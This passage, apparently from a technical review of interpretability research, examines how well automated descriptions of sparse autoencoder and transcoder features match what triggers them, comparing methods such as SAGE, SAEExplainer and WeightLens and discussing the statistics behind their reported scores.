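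One reason may be that PRISM selects texts by a feature's average activation over 512 tokens, which favours texts where the feature is weakly active throughout over texts where it is strongly active once. Another may be that SAE features have fewer separate meanings. Of the four kinds of feature, those from Gemma Scope had the most similar descriptions within each set of five, which Kopf and colleagues take as a sign of a single meaning. This is weak evidence, because five vague descriptions would also resemble one another.

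Zhang and Wang looked for hidden polysemanticity across more than 600 SAEs. They asked whether SAE features could serve as atomic interpretable units, ideally with a one-to-one match between features and concepts. In their test, a judge sees a feature's description and three passages, on which the feature has low, medium and high activation, and has to rank the passages by activation. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. They ran the test on over 28,000 features, grouped by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that comes from the feature.

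The judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but statistically significant overall, and the judge did worse on the dominant features in 65% of the SAEs. The difference was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, Gated and JumpReLU. This limits what the result can explain about FADE's scores, because the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU. Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, about 1.6 times as many as the average active feature in the median SAE.

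The ordering test has the same ambiguity as Clarity, since a judge given a bad description will fail even when the feature is coherent. Better evidence comes from 210 SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on synthetic data, where they knew the underlying concepts and needed no descriptions. The dominant features in these SAEs were also less likely to correspond to a single concept, so at least part of the problem lies in the features.

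### Features for reasoning

A description can also name something much more abstract than the trigger. To find features that represent reasoning, several groups have compared a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on ordinary text. But worked solutions also use words like "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often, so a feature that responds only to such words would easily pass the comparison.

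In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning text and passages from the Pile. They then took the tokens that each feature was most active on and inserted a few into Pile passages in several ways, such as putting three at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding two-word and three-word sequences. If a feature represents reasoning, inserting "wait" into an encyclopedia article should not activate it.

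They measured the effect as the rise in mean activation divided by the standard deviation. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models or a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the 1,400 features divide as follows:

| Effect of inserting tokens | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

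Ma and colleagues report that inserting tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of features, depending on the combination. That range includes the small effects, and they classified each feature by the insertion method that worked best. The claim that a few cue words trigger a feature is convincing mainly for the features in the top row.

They then examined 248 of the features with negligible effects. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might respond to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three successful cases of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as something else. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given".

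With ten attempts, a capable model may find a few exceptions to almost any description. The result would be stronger evidence if features with uncontroversial descriptions had passed the same test. Ma and colleagues also note that a model could represent reasoning across many features, which tests on single features would miss.

Ma and colleagues' theoretical argument suggests why SAE features might respond to cue words rather than to reasoning. When an SAE's decoder vectors are at right angles to each other, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every activation and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose that this amount is 0.3, that the cue "wait" contributes 1 in a single direction, and that the reasoning also has a total size of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. The cue keeps an activation of 0.7, while almost all of the reasoning's activations become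 zero. Real SAEs are messier, and Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for their tests.

It may still be possible to describe these features. The description "the phrase 'Let's break down'" is short and could well be accurate. The fault is in the description "reasoning", which came from the way researchers had selected the features.

### Telling the two apart

A researcher can combine Sensitivity and Clarity to test whether the description or the feature is at fault. A language model writes one set of texts from the feature's activating examples and another from its description alone, and the researcher compares how many in each set activate the feature.

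| Texts from the examples | Texts from the description | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most activate it | Most activate it | The description is adequate for text like the examples |
| Most activate it | Few activate it | The description omits part of the trigger |
| Few activate it | Few activate it | The feature is erratic, or its trigger is hard to see in the examples |
| Few activate it | Most activate it | The examples are too short or unrepresentative |

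FADE's "belt" feature would probably fall in the second row, because a model imitating the feature's examples would repeat the expression "under someone's belt". The comparison is informative because imitation can preserve a pattern that nobody has described.

Tian and colleagues saw a similar difference in early trials. When they added automatically written descriptions to the prompt alongside the examples, fewer of the new texts activated the feature. After inspecting samples, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. The writing model had the examples in both cases, so the descriptions must have made it leave out something it would otherwise have copied.

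The same model should write both sets. Ten texts per set are enough to detect only large differences. If the true shares are 90% and 40%, the difference of 50 points is nearly three times its standard error of 18 points. Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% with a margin of two standard errors takes about 40 texts per set.

When both sets do well, the description may still be incomplete, because the sets may share a bias. Imitations of examples for the "minutes" feature would be recipe instructions, as would many of the texts written from its description, so no one would notice the condition missing from the description.

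When both sets do badly, the feature may be erratic, as in absorption or near a TopK cutoff, or the writer may have missed a simple condition such as "after 'to'". The failed imitations can help decide which, because each is a near miss. Tian and colleagues suggest using them to study the boundary between text that activates a feature and text that does not. If "Paris" follows "to" in every text that activates the feature and in none that doesn't, the feature has a trigger that a short description can state.

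## Can testing descriptions against the model make them more precise?

If a text fits a description but leaves the feature at zero, the description is too broad, and the text may hint at the missing condition. The standard procedure seldom gives explainer models such texts. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 test its own descriptions against the model and revise them. The share of new texts that strongly activated the feature rose from about 30% to 59%, averaged over twelve layers in three models. Such feedback clearly helps, although rewarding descriptions for high activation can fill them with conditions that the feature doesn't need.

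### Near misses from existing text

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search existing text for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They use these "close negatives" as counterexamples to refute descriptions.

The invented feature activates on "minutes" in a command. A search for sentences similar to "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes" might return "The lentils took twenty minutes to soften", which does not activate the feature. This refutes the description "cooking times in recipes". An explainer model that sees both sentences could change it to "cooking instructions that give a time". The new description still leaves out instructions for routers, but any text that fits it activates the feature. Additional recipe passages that activate the feature would not have led to this correction.

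Ma and colleagues also divide the description into structured components, partly because a single phrase handles polysemantic features badly. Suppose a feature activates on "to Paris" and, separately, on the names of perfumes, and the description has one component for each. If the first component reads "the word 'Paris'", the sentence "We spent a weekend in Paris" refutes it, because the feature doesn't activate on that sentence. The second component is unaffected. The explainer then refines the description step by step in a tree. The tree can hold several revisions of the same description, so later revisions don't all have to build on a bad one.

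They report that the structured format and the tree both improve descriptions, and that testing on close negatives exposes biases in existing methods. One of these is presumably a bias towards broad descriptions, such as "stop" for "don't stop".

If the corpus has no near misses for a search to find, as in Dugan and colleagues' "Tom" example, someone has to write them.

### Letting the explainer run experiments

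In SAGE, GPT-5 writes the missing sentences itself. It plays several roles in a loop:

1. As explainer, it reads ten of the feature's top-activating passages and proposes four hypotheses about the trigger. The prompt requires at least one negative control, which is a guess about text that should leave the feature inactive.
2. It writes a test text for each hypothesis. The program runs the text through the model and measures the feature's activation.
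3. As analyzer, it compares the activation with the prediction. It can accept the hypothesis, reject it after repeated failures, or refine it after a partial success. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, it can also keep the hypothesis for the moment and try a different text.
4. As reviewer, it checks whether each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests and can ask for more. After at most three reviews, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a final description.

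One of the features Han and colleagues tested comes from a transcoder for the language model Qwen3 4B. Neuronpedia described it as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not activate on either. SAGE's final description is narrower, naming the "'t" in "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, activates on code that uses locks to coordinate threads. SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and added to the description that ordinary uses of "lock" have no effect. Neuronpedia's description was already close, since it mentioned multithreading, but it did not include this limit.

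The loop is only as good as the tests GPT-5 generates. A test on "can't" would have supported the hypothesis about all negative contractions. If half of the texts that fit a description activate the feature, three independent tests will all succeed one time in eight. If 80% do, all three will succeed just over half the time, so a description that is slightly too broad will often pass.

Some of the final descriptions resemble lists of test results. One description of a Qwen3 4B feature lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as triggers and excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". It is precise about these six words, but the reader has to guess which other words trigger the feature.

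*NeuronScope* (2026) takes a similar approach to neurons. Several agents split what activates a neuron into separate meanings, then revise the descriptions according to the activations they measure.

### Generative accuracy

Han and colleagues evaluate descriptions mainly by generative accuracy. A language model writes *N* sentences from the description alone, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature strongly enough:

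$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{t \in s_k} f(t) > \tfrac{1}{2}M\right]$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ of sentence $s_k$, and $M$ is the highest activation in the feature's ten top-activating examples. A sentence counts as a success only if the feature's activation exceeds $M/2$ on at least one token.

This makes the score stricter than Clarity, which counts any activation above that of ordinary text. In the invented "belt" example, four texts written from the full expression had activations of 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a Clarity of 1.0. If the strongest example in the corpus reaches 5, the threshold is 2.5, three of the four texts exceed it, and generative accuracy is 0.75. If one unusual passage in the corpus reaches 8, the threshold rises to 4 and the score falls to 0.25, even though the description and the texts are the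 same.

SAGE's second score, predictive accuracy, is a version of simulation on held-out passages. The table gives averages over the four layers that Han and colleagues tested in each model. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
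| Qwen3 4B (transcoder) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All twelve layers | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 also wrote the Neuronpedia descriptions in this comparison, using examples from the same source. The difference therefore comes from the procedure. SAGE gives GPT-5 the test results, but it also calls GPT-5 many more times. Predictive accuracy rose by only 0.07, so someone who relied on simulation would have missed most of the improvement.

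With only ten features per layer, the results for single layers are uncertain. The overall gain in generative accuracy, 0.28, is much more certain. A score between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 120 features the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of at most 0.065.

SAGE is also expensive. With ten initial hypotheses, it used about 26,500 tokens per turn. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a single turn for each of a million features would cost $26,500, compared with the $200 that Paulo and colleagues calculated for the standard procedure. This makes SAGE too expensive to run on whole SAEs, but an auditor could still use it to check a few dozen features.

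### Training an explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs its tests during training, so that the finished explainer can describe a new feature without further tests. The explainer uses only the feature's decoder vector and reads no passages.

The explainer starts out as the instruction-tuned version of the model that the feature comes from, which guarantees that the vectors have the right length. A fixed prompt asks for a description of a feature and contains a placeholder token. After the model's second layer, the program adds the decoder vector **d** to the placeholder's stream vector **h**:

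$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}\,\mathbf{d}$$

The fraction scales **d** to the same length as **h**, so that it is large enough to affect the later layers without overwhelming the other information. These layers process the altered vector and produce the description.

At first the model cannot interpret such a vector. He and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on existing Neuronpedia descriptions, using 10,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B. The model learns the format and the basic task, but it also learns to reproduce any vagueness in those descriptions.

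To produce the feedback, the explainer next writes six candidate descriptions for each of 5,000 other features. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred description. The rejected description is the best of those that score at least 15% lower, or the lowest-scoring candidate if none do. He and colleagues leave out features for which even the best candidate scores too low or all six score about the same.

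They then train the explainer on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a preferred description $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability that the explainer gives to a description for this feature, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy from before the round. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred description becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the explainer may move from the frozen copy.

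In the second round, the improved explainer writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and the process repeats. Training for one layer of the 9B model takes about 9 to 11 hours on a single A100 GPU, most of it spent writing and testing candidates.

Two examples show how descriptions changed over the course of training. The numbers in brackets are generative accuracy.

| Feature | After fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
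|---|---|---|---|
| 9386, Llama 3.1 8B | Naval ships and their specifications (0.0) | Shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates (0.8) | Shipbuilding and commissioning, especially for the Royal Navy, with cancellations and fates (1.0) |
| 16352, Gemma 2 9B | HTML tags and their attributes (0.0) | The opening HTML tag for a table footnote (0.0) | The opening and closing HTML tags for superscript (1.0) |

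The initial descriptions of both features named a related topic. The correction to the second is cleaner because the final description names a specific tag that anyone can type. The description of the first also became more specific, but it isn't obvious whether the feature requires a mention of the Royal Navy, requires a mention of the cancellations, or responds to either one.

### How much the feedback adds

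He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new features per layer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten sentences from each description, with a different prompt from the one used in training, and a sentence had to exceed half of the highest activation stored on Neuronpedia. They also scored Neuronpedia's default descriptions, by GPT-4o mini, and newer ones by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the generative accuracies in percent:

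| Model and layer | Default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |
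| Average | 27.4 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

SAEExplainer scores highest on every layer, but using Claude as the explainer model, without any feedback, could have produced about three quarters of its average lead over the default descriptions. More capable explainer models made little difference in Puri and colleagues' tests. These newer ones help considerably, at least on this measure, though most of the sentences written from their descriptions still failed.

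The comparison with Claude understates the effect of feedback, because SAEExplainer is a smaller model that was trained on GPT-4o mini's descriptions and is never given a passage. Comparing its training stages is more informative. On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first DPO round raised generative accuracy by 26%, and the final accuracy was 58%. If He and colleagues mean percentage points, the explainer scored at most about 32% before any feedback, close to the 34% scored by the descriptions it was trained on.

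The lead over the strongest baselines is less certain. For the same layer, He and colleagues calculate an advantage of 5.9 points over GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7. That calculation uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5, but their main results list 54.5. With the higher score, the advantage falls to 3.9 points, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The advantage over Claude's descriptions was even smaller.

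Every method did poorly on layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B. The strict threshold for generative accuracy can't be the main reason, because a much easier test gave a similar result. In that test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated to the description, and the description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. If each of the first five had just a 20% chance of activating the feature, and the unrelated ones never did, about 67% of descriptions would pass. SAEExplainer's descriptions passed for 51% of the features on this layer, and the default descriptions for 38%. So for many features, probably none of the five sentences meant to activate the feature did so.

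SAE size doesn't explain the result either, since the SAE for layer 10 has the same number of features. He et al. also found a dip in the middle of Gemma 2 9B and suggest that features there are harder to put into words. The features may also have low sensitivity. He et al. did not test how often imitations of the activating examples activate the features, so we don't know how much of the failure is due to the descriptions.

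### The Dart example

Feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B shows both the strength of SAEExplainer and a problem with its reward. Neuronpedia describes the feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When a language model used this description to write a sentence about an HTML template with a button, the feature's activation stayed at zero.

SAEExplainer's description mentions the programming language Dart, the dart:core library, foundation.dart (a file from the Flutter toolkit), the "Zone" class, and the concepts "async" and "Future". The sentence written from this description includes all of these and activates the feature at 135.5. The highest activation Neuronpedia had stored for the feature was 80.6.

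The second description is clearly more useful for activating the feature, but it doesn't identify which part is the trigger. The feature may activate on any mention of Dart, in which case the other items don't matter, or it may activate on "Future" in code, including code in other languages. We can't tell which from a sentence that contains all six items. Testing six more sentences, each with one item left out, would help a lot.

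Activations above the stored maximum are weaker evidence than He and colleagues suggest when they take them as confirmation that their method goes beyond imitation. People who write about Dart seldom put six such terms in one sentence, so a text designed to contain them all may well exceed anything in a sample of natural text. The sentence in their other example is similarly packed. It was written from a description about film titles that contain "Hates", and it lists three such titles. Its activation is 12.4, more than four times the stored maximum of about 3.0. GPT-5 had described the feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", and the sentence written from that description had an activation of zero. GPT-5's description was plainly too broad, but the feature may need only the capitalised word "Hates", with no film involved.

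The reward encourages such crowding in two ways. It doesn't favor simpler candidates, so if extra related terms raise the activation, the candidate that lists them scores higher. It also depends only on the best of four texts. Suppose one candidate's texts reach activations of 100, 0, 0 and 0, while another's reach 80 each time. The first scores 100 and the second 80, so the first becomes the preferred description and the second can become the rejected one. With a stored maximum of 100, generative accuracy would be 25% for the first and 100% for the second. He and colleagues describe the rejected candidates as plausible but non-activating, but their rule can reject one that activates the feature every time.

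Averaging the four texts would remove this second fault. The fault cannot have done too much harm, because there was a rise in generative accuracy, which measures how reliably the sentences succeed.

He and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off. When they increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose steadily, but a score for how well descriptions match the feature's output fell. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation narrows the meaning of descriptions. This is reasonable, though a description could become less accurate about a feature's output without becoming less accurate about what triggers it.

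A direct check would need a score for coverage, such as Purity, and their evaluation has none. They report how much higher activations are on sentences that fit the description than on sentences that don't, and interpret a large gap as a sign of sharp boundaries. But their prompt asks for non-fitting sentences that are completely unrelated to the description. The gap between Dart code and gardening would be just as large if the description had no sharp boundary.

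Their best evidence on boundaries comes from people. Three annotators received a description and two texts, one that strongly activates the feature and a similar one on which it is zero, and had to pick the first. Each judged 50 features, so guessing would give 25 correct answers. These are the average results:

| Descriptions | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Default Neuronpedia | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
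| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

The inactive texts were near misses, so this test was much harder than detection with random passages. People did little better than chance with the default descriptions, but were right most of the time with SAEExplainer's. SAEExplainer's lead of three answers over Claude could easily be luck. Despite any unnecessary detail in SAEExplainer's descriptions, people could use them to tell activating text from similar text. But the test could not have revealed that a description was too narrow, because an active text about Dart that mentioned only two of the six items would still look like the better choice.

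### Reading the decoder vector without feedback

Meng and colleagues give their explainer the same kind of input as He and colleagues. They add a scaled decoder vector to the residual stream at the SAE's layer, and fine-tune only the later layers to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions. Their training has no second stage that rewards or penalises descriptions based on the model's activations.

The finished model needs no corpus or passages, and with a simple linear adapter it can describe features from another language model. Meng and colleagues evaluate it by asking a language model whether each new description agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best agreement was 56% on their "gold" set of 1,000 features, whose reference descriptions had passed their strictest quality filter, and 80.5% on a set of 200 features with low index numbers, which the SAE's training favours. Agreement was lower for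 smaller models and in later layers. In Gemma 3 27B, with 12,000 training descriptions per layer, it fell from 49% at layer 16 to 20% at layer 53.

These percentages can't be compared with generative accuracy. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove that a description is correct, since the references are also inferred from examples. If the reference for a feature is "belt", the more exact "having something under one's belt" might count as a failure, and the training does not favor it.

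Meng and colleagues' quality filter should help, but "cooking times in recipes" would pass it if all the examples were recipes. After its first stage of training, He and colleagues' explainer, like Meng and colleagues' model, had only learned to imitate Neuronpedia, and its generative accuracy was the lowest of the three stages. Meng and colleagues used filtered descriptions and often more of them, so their model may do better. Scoring its descriptions by generative accuracy would show whether it does.

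Neither explainer receives the encoder vector, and better training data would not change that. The encoder and decoder vectors are often related, which is presumably why an explainer can learn to infer triggers from decoder vectors alone. He and colleagues found that features with very different decoder vectors rarely received similar descriptions from SAEExplainer, but that test suits a model whose only input is the decoder vector. Such a model has little information for distinguishing the triggers of features that have nearly the same decoder vectors but respond to different text, such as Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives.

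## Can a feature's weights show which tokens trigger it?

The encoder vector determines when a feature activates, so researchers should be able to read at least part of the trigger from it without looking at any text. This works for many token-based features, where researchers can find the tokens in the weights and confirm them by running each one through the model. It works much less well for context-dependent features, which seem to be the larger group in two of the three models tested so far.

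### What earlier features contribute

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to read transcoder weights in this way. The stream vector **x** at a token is the sum of the token's embedding **t**, whatever the attention heads have added, and the outputs of the earlier MLP layers. If transcoders stand in for those layers, each earlier feature *j* adds $f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$ to the stream. The dot product with the encoder vector of a later feature *i* then splits up in the same way:

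$$\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} \;=\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{t} \;+\; \sum_j f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_i) \;+\; \text{attention terms and constants}$$

Each earlier feature adds its activation $f_j$ times the product $\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_i$ to the later feature's sum. The activation depends on the text, but the product is the same for every text. For example, if the product is 0.5 for an earlier feature that responds to Polish surnames, that feature adds 2 to the sum when its activation is 4, and nothing when the text has no such names. A researcher who knows the product is 0.5 can therefore tell, before reading any text, that Polish surnames push the later feature towards activating.

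SAEs don't allow this calculation across an MLP layer. An SAE feature before the layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect depends on the text. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps trigger the later feature. But as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, it wouldn't show whether English surnames also trigger it, or whether Polish ones sometimes don't.

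The first term of the sum, $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}$, doesn't depend on earlier features. Calculating it for every token in the vocabulary ranks the tokens by how much their embeddings contribute directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish and other European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well this works in blind case studies, where they tried to identify a feature's trigger without seeing any text that activates it. For feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder, they picked a passage on which it was strongly active, kept the words hidden, and calculated which earlier features had contributed. Two of these were first-layer features at the same token, and their top-ranked tokens were variants of the semicolon. Others contributed from earlier tokens through attention,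 and their rankings pointed to years, an opening parenthesis and surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature activates on semicolons in citations. Its top-activating examples turned out to include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This description is more exact than "semicolons", but only part of it came from the weights, which showed what each earlier feature responds to. Activations on particular passages showed that years and parentheses were part of the trigger. The rules of the exercise allowed the use of these activations as long as the words stayed hidden.

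### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated the part that needs no passages. Their method, WeightLens, describes each transcoder feature by a list of tokens, starting in the first layer and working upwards:

1. It ranks all tokens by $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}$ and keeps the outliers as candidates. An outlier has a score at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
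2. It calculates $\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_i$ for all features in earlier layers and picks out the unusually strong connections, this time with a threshold of 3. The tokens in those features' own descriptions become candidates too.
3. It runs every candidate through the model on its own and discards those that leave the feature at zero.
4. It reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "preparing" becomes "prepare".

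The third step has to handle many tokens inherited from unrelated features. If connection strengths followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer would exceed the threshold of 3 by chance, so a feature in layer 20 would inherit tokens from about 440 unrelated features. Only one or two of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens would pass the stricter token threshold by chance.

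Feature L20F8684 in Gemma 2 2B, which activates on forms of the word "all", needs both the inherited tokens and the test. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its weights with its behaviour on "The team completed all". A program called Circuit Tracer calculated the actual contributions for that text.

| Feature | Top tokens by direct projection | Largest contributions on "The team completed all" |
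|---|---|---|
| L20F8684 | "Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente" | Embedding of "all" (8.91), L18F8684 (8.03) |
| L18F8684 | "All", "all", "ALL" | Embedding of "all" (60.67), L0F1735 (8.39) |

The direct projection of L20F8684 gives three fragments of names, none of which activates the feature. The embedding of "all" contributes too, but other tokens evidently rank above it. A feature's activation depends on the sum of all contributions, and the projection shows only the one from the token's embedding. "All" also activates L18F8684, which has a very strong connection to L20F8684, while the name fragments presumably get no such boost from earlier features. WeightLens inherits "all" from L18F8684, and the single-token test removes "Penh" and the other name fragments.

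The same test can also remove a correct answer. L3F9607 activates on Python code that draws plots, and Neuronpedia describes it as "snippets of python code using matplotlib". It has a strong connection to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it on its own, so WeightLens drops them. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which activates the feature on its own and often appears in its top-activating examples. WeightLens and Neuronpedia each found a different part of what the feature responds to. Text written from the description "receptor" should activate the feature, so Clarity would be high and Purity low.

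Dropping candidate tokens is often the right decision for context-dependent features. The invented "minutes" feature does not activate on the word alone, so WeightLens would produce no description of it rather than one that is too broad.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues assume that a characteristic token activates the feature both without context and in any context, but they test only whether it does so without context. A feature that activates on "Paris" alone but not on "a weekend in Paris" would still pass their test with the description "Paris".

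### Connections that do nothing

The name fragments in the "all" example are probably due to interference. A model has many more features than its stream has dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Many products $\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_i$ are therefore well above zero even though the corresponding connections play no useful part in the computation.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of interference in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to measure in detail. In one case, the direct path from the token "IN" most strongly promotes "utions", as if to complete a word. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the connection can only have made the model's predictions worse.

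In another of their examples, a transcoder feature activates strongly only on line breaks, and its strongest activations are all in repeated declarations in program code. The feature's largest positive weights are for token positions, but these are misleading because position information arriving through attention nearly cancels their influence. The weight for the line break is among the weak positive ones, so anyone who looked only at the largest weights would miss the trigger.

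The most important weights here are negative. Attention brings in the information that the surrounding text is code, at both line breaks and other whitespace. Strong negative weights for the other whitespace tokens keep the feature at zero on them. WeightLens would probably give this feature no description, because a line break without code around it should not activate the feature.

Turner and colleagues brought the relevant weights to the top by ranking weights according to their estimated effect on the model's output. But estimating these effects took about 537 million tokens of text, and they say the method does not scale well to frontier models.

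A cheaper correction came from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. It multiplies each fixed connection by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{j\to i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j\,f_i]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i]}\;(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)$$

The averages run over the tokens of a corpus. Suppose one earlier feature has a connection of 2 to the target but is never active at the same time as the target, so its TWERA is 0. Another has a connection of 0.5 and a weighted average activation of 6, so its TWERA is 3 and it ranks above the first. The correction matters because many connections in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

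However, TWERA makes the result depend on the corpus again. If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the corpus, as in Dugan and colleagues' example, TWERA would give weight to features for "Hello" whether or not they are part of the trigger. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that TWERA values can differ greatly from the original weights, and see this as limiting its use in a method meant to rely on weights alone. The single-token test deals with interference without a corpus, but it works only for one-token triggers.

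### How many features, and how well

WeightLens found at least one validated token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share is high in early layers, drops in the middle and partly recovers towards the end. Few features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have a validated token, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe most of the rest as extremely context-dependent. GPT-2 has no such drop, and they suggest that the difference may come from how Gemma and Llama encode token positions.

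A feature with a validated token is not necessarily token-based, as the "receptor" example shows. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M by hand, only 6 seemed to activate on a single token regardless of context. Of 50 features from an SAE trained on the same activations, 16 did. These are small samples from one layer, but they suggest that the WeightLens percentages overstate how many features can be fully explained by their weights.

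The scores below are averages over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. In the second row, the description also lists tokens that the feature promotes. In the third, GPT-4o mini rewrites both lists as a short statement.

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
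| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

WeightLens has the highest Clarity score in every layer, averaging 0.13 more than MaxAct*, and doesn't use an explainer model. Its Purity is low, which is consistent with the "receptor" example. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this as a sign that many of these features also depend on context in ways that the tokens do not capture.

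The lead on Clarity needs careful interpretation because the validation step resembles the Clarity test, and MaxAct* descriptions don't go through a similar check. Features that pass validation are also easier for every method to describe, since Neuronpedia's descriptions do worst on context-dependent features.

If the baselines' averages included these harder features, the comparison would be unfair. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do not say which features they used for the baselines. They also scored the same baselines next to their attention-based method, where MaxAct* averaged 0.43, compared with 0.50 next to WeightLens. In layer 12, Neuronpedia scored 0.14, compared with 0.28. Both baselines score higher next to WeightLens in six of the ten layers and nearly the same in the other four. Most likely, the comparison with WeightLens covers only features with validated descriptions, for the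 baselines too. In that case WeightLens's lead is real, but it applies only to the third of features that suit the method.

Across a whole transcoder, using WeightLens wherever it has a validated description and MaxAct* everywhere else would raise average Clarity by only about 0.04, a third of 0.13. WeightLens alone would average about 0.21 if features without a description counted as zero. Scoring them as zero is somewhat harsh, since a missing description doesn't mislead anyone as a wrong one does.

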